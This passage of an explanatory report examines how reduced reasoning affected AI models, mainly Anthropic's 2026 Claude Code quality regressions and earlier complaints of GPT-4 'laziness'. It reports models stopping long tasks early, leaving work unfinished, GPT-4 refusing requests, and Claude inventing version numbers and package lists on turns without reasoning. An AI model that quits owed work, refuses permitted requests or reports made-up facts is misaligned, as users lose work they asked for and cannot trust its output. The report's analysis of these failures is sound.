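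Chen and colleagues measure how close a trained model comes to its single-message accuracy when a problem arrives in pieces, and how much of the gap between the two conditions training closes. For example, if a model scores 90% with everything in one list, and training raises its score in pieces from 60% to 84%, it reaches 93% of its single-message accuracy (84/90) and closes 80% of the gap (24 of 30 points). On school mathematics problems, the five models they trained reached 92–100% on the first measure and 75–100% on the second. Accuracy rose while conversations used up to 33% fewer tokens, probably because the models stopped producing full solutions to half-specified problems.

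The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. With a little further training, they also closed most of the gap on database queries and calls to software tools. The tests used the same kind of simulated user as Laban and colleagues did, one that always supplies every necessary detail by the last message. A real user may never supply some of them, and a model that has learned to answer once the details are complete must then decide whether to keep asking, state an assumption, or decline.

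## Reports from deployed products

Researchers chose the tasks and settings in the experiments so far, but users of commercial products bring their own tasks and mostly accept the developer's settings, which can change at any time. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming agent Claude Code that reduced what the model wrote or could reread. Users complained for weeks before the company found the causes.

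### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code works on a programmer's computer, where it reads files, edits them and runs commands. Each of these actions is a tool call, and the model can think or write a few words between calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to these changes:

| Change | In effect | What the model lost |
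|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Some of its thinking, unless the user raised the setting |
| Bug in the deletion of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Its earlier reasoning, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the instructions | April 16 to 20 | Text between tool calls and in final replies |

Programmers who sent requests directly to the models, rather than through Claude Code or two related products, were not affected, so the fault was in the software around the models.

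Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, but users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. The company eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and restored the old default.

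The internal tests and the complaints could both be right. A small average loss in accuracy can fall mostly on the hardest tasks, as it did for several models trained to be brief. People with hard tasks would then be more likely to notice it. Anthropic published no scores for the two levels, so the size of the loss is unknown.

The second change was meant to save time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of the conversation for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. Once that copy expires, the system has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour.

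Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a tool call, the software deleted even the current turn's reasoning. Claude's edits remained in its context without the reasons for them, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

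Unlike in the other kinds of shortened reasoning, the model wrote the steps and then lost them. In the apples problem, this would be like erasing "23 − 20 = 3" before the model adds 6. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

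### A word limit that passed its tests

The third change came with Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. According to Anthropic, this makes the model better at hard problems but uses more tokens. The company therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request. The line set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail.

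Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no loss on the evaluations it had chosen, and released it on April 16. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

Running the original evaluations for longer might not have helped. An agent can use the text between tool calls to note what a file contained or what it still has to check. Limiting that text could do harm only on long tasks, in which case a set of short tasks would not reveal the problem. This explanation is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop.

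A loss of this size is also easy to miss by chance. If the true success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a standard statistical test with 500 separate attempts per prompt would fail to detect the drop about four times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 2,900 attempts per prompt, though running both prompts on the same tasks can reduce that number.

The 3% drop could also be due to chance, since someone who runs many evaluations will see a few drops that way. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, but Anthropic gives no range of uncertainty and doesn't say whether the 3% means percentage points. InfoQ describes the result as a 3% drop in quality, which is broader than a drop on one evaluation.

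InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract the instructions and got better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. However, the script targeted five problems, including the model's failure to reread its sources, so the improvement can't be attributed to longer text alone.

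Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the prompt's lines separately. It will gradually release changes that might reduce capability, and more of its staff will use the same version as the public.

### What users measured

The best-known user analysis appeared in early April on Anthropic's GitHub issue tracker for Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that readers linked the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, and included a long report based on months of logs.

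*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Claude wrote the report at the request of benvanik, who supplied the data.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read (%) | 6.2 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
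| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it resembles a model that answers before it has the information it needs. The first three rows measure behavior rather than errors, since an edit to an unread file can be correct. Interruptions are a closer measure of quality, because a user who interrupts has usually seen something go wrong.

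The three causes that Anthropic identified fit the kinds of symptoms but not their timing, although InfoQ concludes that the symptoms closely match the causes. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs overlap with the deletion bug for only a week and end before the word limit began. At most, the lower default can explain the smaller decline in March.

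The user's work also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In early March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Closer supervision of fewer sessions could explain some of the difference in interruptions, but the expansion came too late to explain the drop in mid-February. The first period also contains only about 1,160 edits, judging by the report's percentages, compared with about 14,900 in the last.

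Some of the other numbers are weaker evidence. A script that stopped Claude from quitting when it wrote phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?" triggered 173 times in 17 days after March 8, and the report gives a count of zero before then. But benvanik took the phrases from incidents after March 8, so they would tend to match that period best.

The report also says requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March, mostly because of failed work. It counts 1,498 requests for all of February, but its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to February 12. The February count is probably incomplete, which would exaggerate the increase.

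### Estimating reasoning that nobody can read

The report's main claim is that Claude's thinking became much shorter. In early March, Claude Code gradually stopped showing this thinking, but each thinking block still came with a signature, a string of characters that users can't read. In 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.971 with the text's length. benvanik used signature lengths to estimate that the median thinking block had about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

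However, McCanna says the text that Claude Code saves on a user's computer is only a summary, so the correlation doesn't show how well signatures track the original reasoning.

The median length of a thinking block can also fall when the total amount of thinking doesn't. If a model goes from thinking once for 2,400 characters before a series of tool calls to thinking for 600 characters before each of four calls, the median drops by 75% while the total stays the same. The total for each task would be a better measure.

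The report also suggests that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to demand. It says the highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest before the thinking was hidden and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards. The 8.8 depends on one hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the later ratio falls to 2.6, the same as before, so there is little sign of rationing in these numbers.

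Cherny answered on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the discussion site Hacker News. He said that hiding the thinking changed only the display, and he pointed to two other changes to explain the fall in thinking. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think instead of working with a fixed budget, became the default with Opus 4.6 on February 9. The lower default effort followed on March 3 (Anthropic's later account says March 4). Only the first change can explain a fall that had happened by late February.

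Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes Cherny as denying that reasoning had been reduced. That description fits the change in the display, but Cherny accepted in his reply that the other two changes would have affected how much the model thought.

Logs with hidden reasoning can still show which files an agent read, what it edited, when it stopped and how often the user stepped in, but not whether it rejected an option or never considered it. Anthropic can see more than these logs show, and Cherny later examined five conversations that a user had sent in, in which every request used high effort. Cherny reported that the model had produced no reasoning at all on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

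This is the most direct evidence from the episode that skipped reasoning led to errors, but it comes from five conversations that someone picked because they went wrong. To find out how risky it is to skip thinking, Anthropic would also have to count the turns without reasoning that went fine. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the company investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another kept getting poor results. The April 23 account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

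### Earlier complaints about OpenAI's models

Users complained about "lazy" models before reasoning models existed. In late 2023, many said that GPT-4 was refusing requests or leaving work unfinished. OpenAI's ChatGPT account (ChatGPTapp, 2023) replied on December 8 that the company had not updated the model since November 11 and that the behavior "certainly isn't intentional". In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI added that the problem might affect only some prompts, and that staff and customers could take a long time to notice such patterns.

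OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (January 2024) announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", in which the model doesn't complete a task. The announcement doesn't include a cause or a rate. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy!" (Nagpaul, 2024). Unfinished work can have causes other than too little reasoning. For example, a model might work out a whole program but write only half of it.

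When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, it used a router that sent each prompt to one of several versions of the model, with a thinking mode for harder tasks, according to VentureBeat. On August 8, Altman wrote that this "autoswitcher" had failed for part of the previous day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), he promised to change how the router decides, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on thinking manually.

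Presumably the fault sent some hard questions to a version that answered without thinking. Altman gave no figures for the loss in accuracy, which would have depended on how many questions needed the thinking mode. OpenAI later let paying users choose between two thinking times. According to TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers*, the default became "Standard" instead of the longer "Extended". Anthropic later made a similar change in Claude Code and then reversed it.

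### Developers' advice on effort and early stopping

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a November 2026 guide for developers, says the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task, more often at low and medium effort. The model may list what remains, offer to continue, or halt at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. In March, benvanik's script was catching similar behavior in an older model.

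The guide recommends adding a section to the system prompt that tells the model not to stop "while you still owe work the user asked for". It doesn't give the rate of early stopping with or without this text, so developers have to measure the benefit themselves.

Anthropic suggests starting at high effort for most work. Going from medium to high raised scores on most of its coding and office-work evaluations. Levels above high brought uneven gains, and extra-high effort improved internal coding scores only slightly while using many more tokens. Low effort suits quick, well-specified tasks, where Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at higher levels.

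At high effort, the model wastes reasoning on easy messages because it thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Asking it to answer without deliberating didn't stop the thinking at medium effort or above. A developer who wants quick replies to easy requests therefore has to lower the effort for those turns.

The same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking on different models, so Anthropic advises developers to test the levels again when they switch models. Users' reports of changed effort levels in August 2026 remain unconfirmed.

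### Real use without a control group

Reports from products cover situations that the experiments leave out. For example, the deletion bug caused problems in sessions that someone left for an hour and then resumed, and none of the benchmarks described earlier includes such a session. The reports also show that most Claude Code users stayed on the default, medium effort, even after Anthropic pointed out the setting, so the company's choice of default largely determined how much reasoning they got.

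But it is hard to tell from these reports how much accuracy fell. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) relays a claim by Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, that his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Unless the team compared the same tasks before and after, some of that drop could be due to harder tasks.

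Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign of decline. Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, which suggests a long-standing weakness. Complaints are even less reliable evidence of decline, because people may get used to a good tool and start to notice its faults, a possibility raised in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*.

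Overlapping changes make the causes harder to separate. Between March 26 and April 7, a Claude Code user could have had both lower effort and deleted reasoning. Someone who had manually set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have avoided both. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft quoted in Nolan's earlier article, had set the effort to the maximum and still found the work "extremely sloppy", which the lower default can't explain.

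Comparing users who changed the effort setting with those who didn't would help only a little, because people who raise it probably have harder tasks. A developer could get a much clearer answer by giving a random share of users a new default and comparing how often each group interrupts the agent or undoes its edits. Anthropic's planned gradual releases would allow this if the company chose the first users at random.
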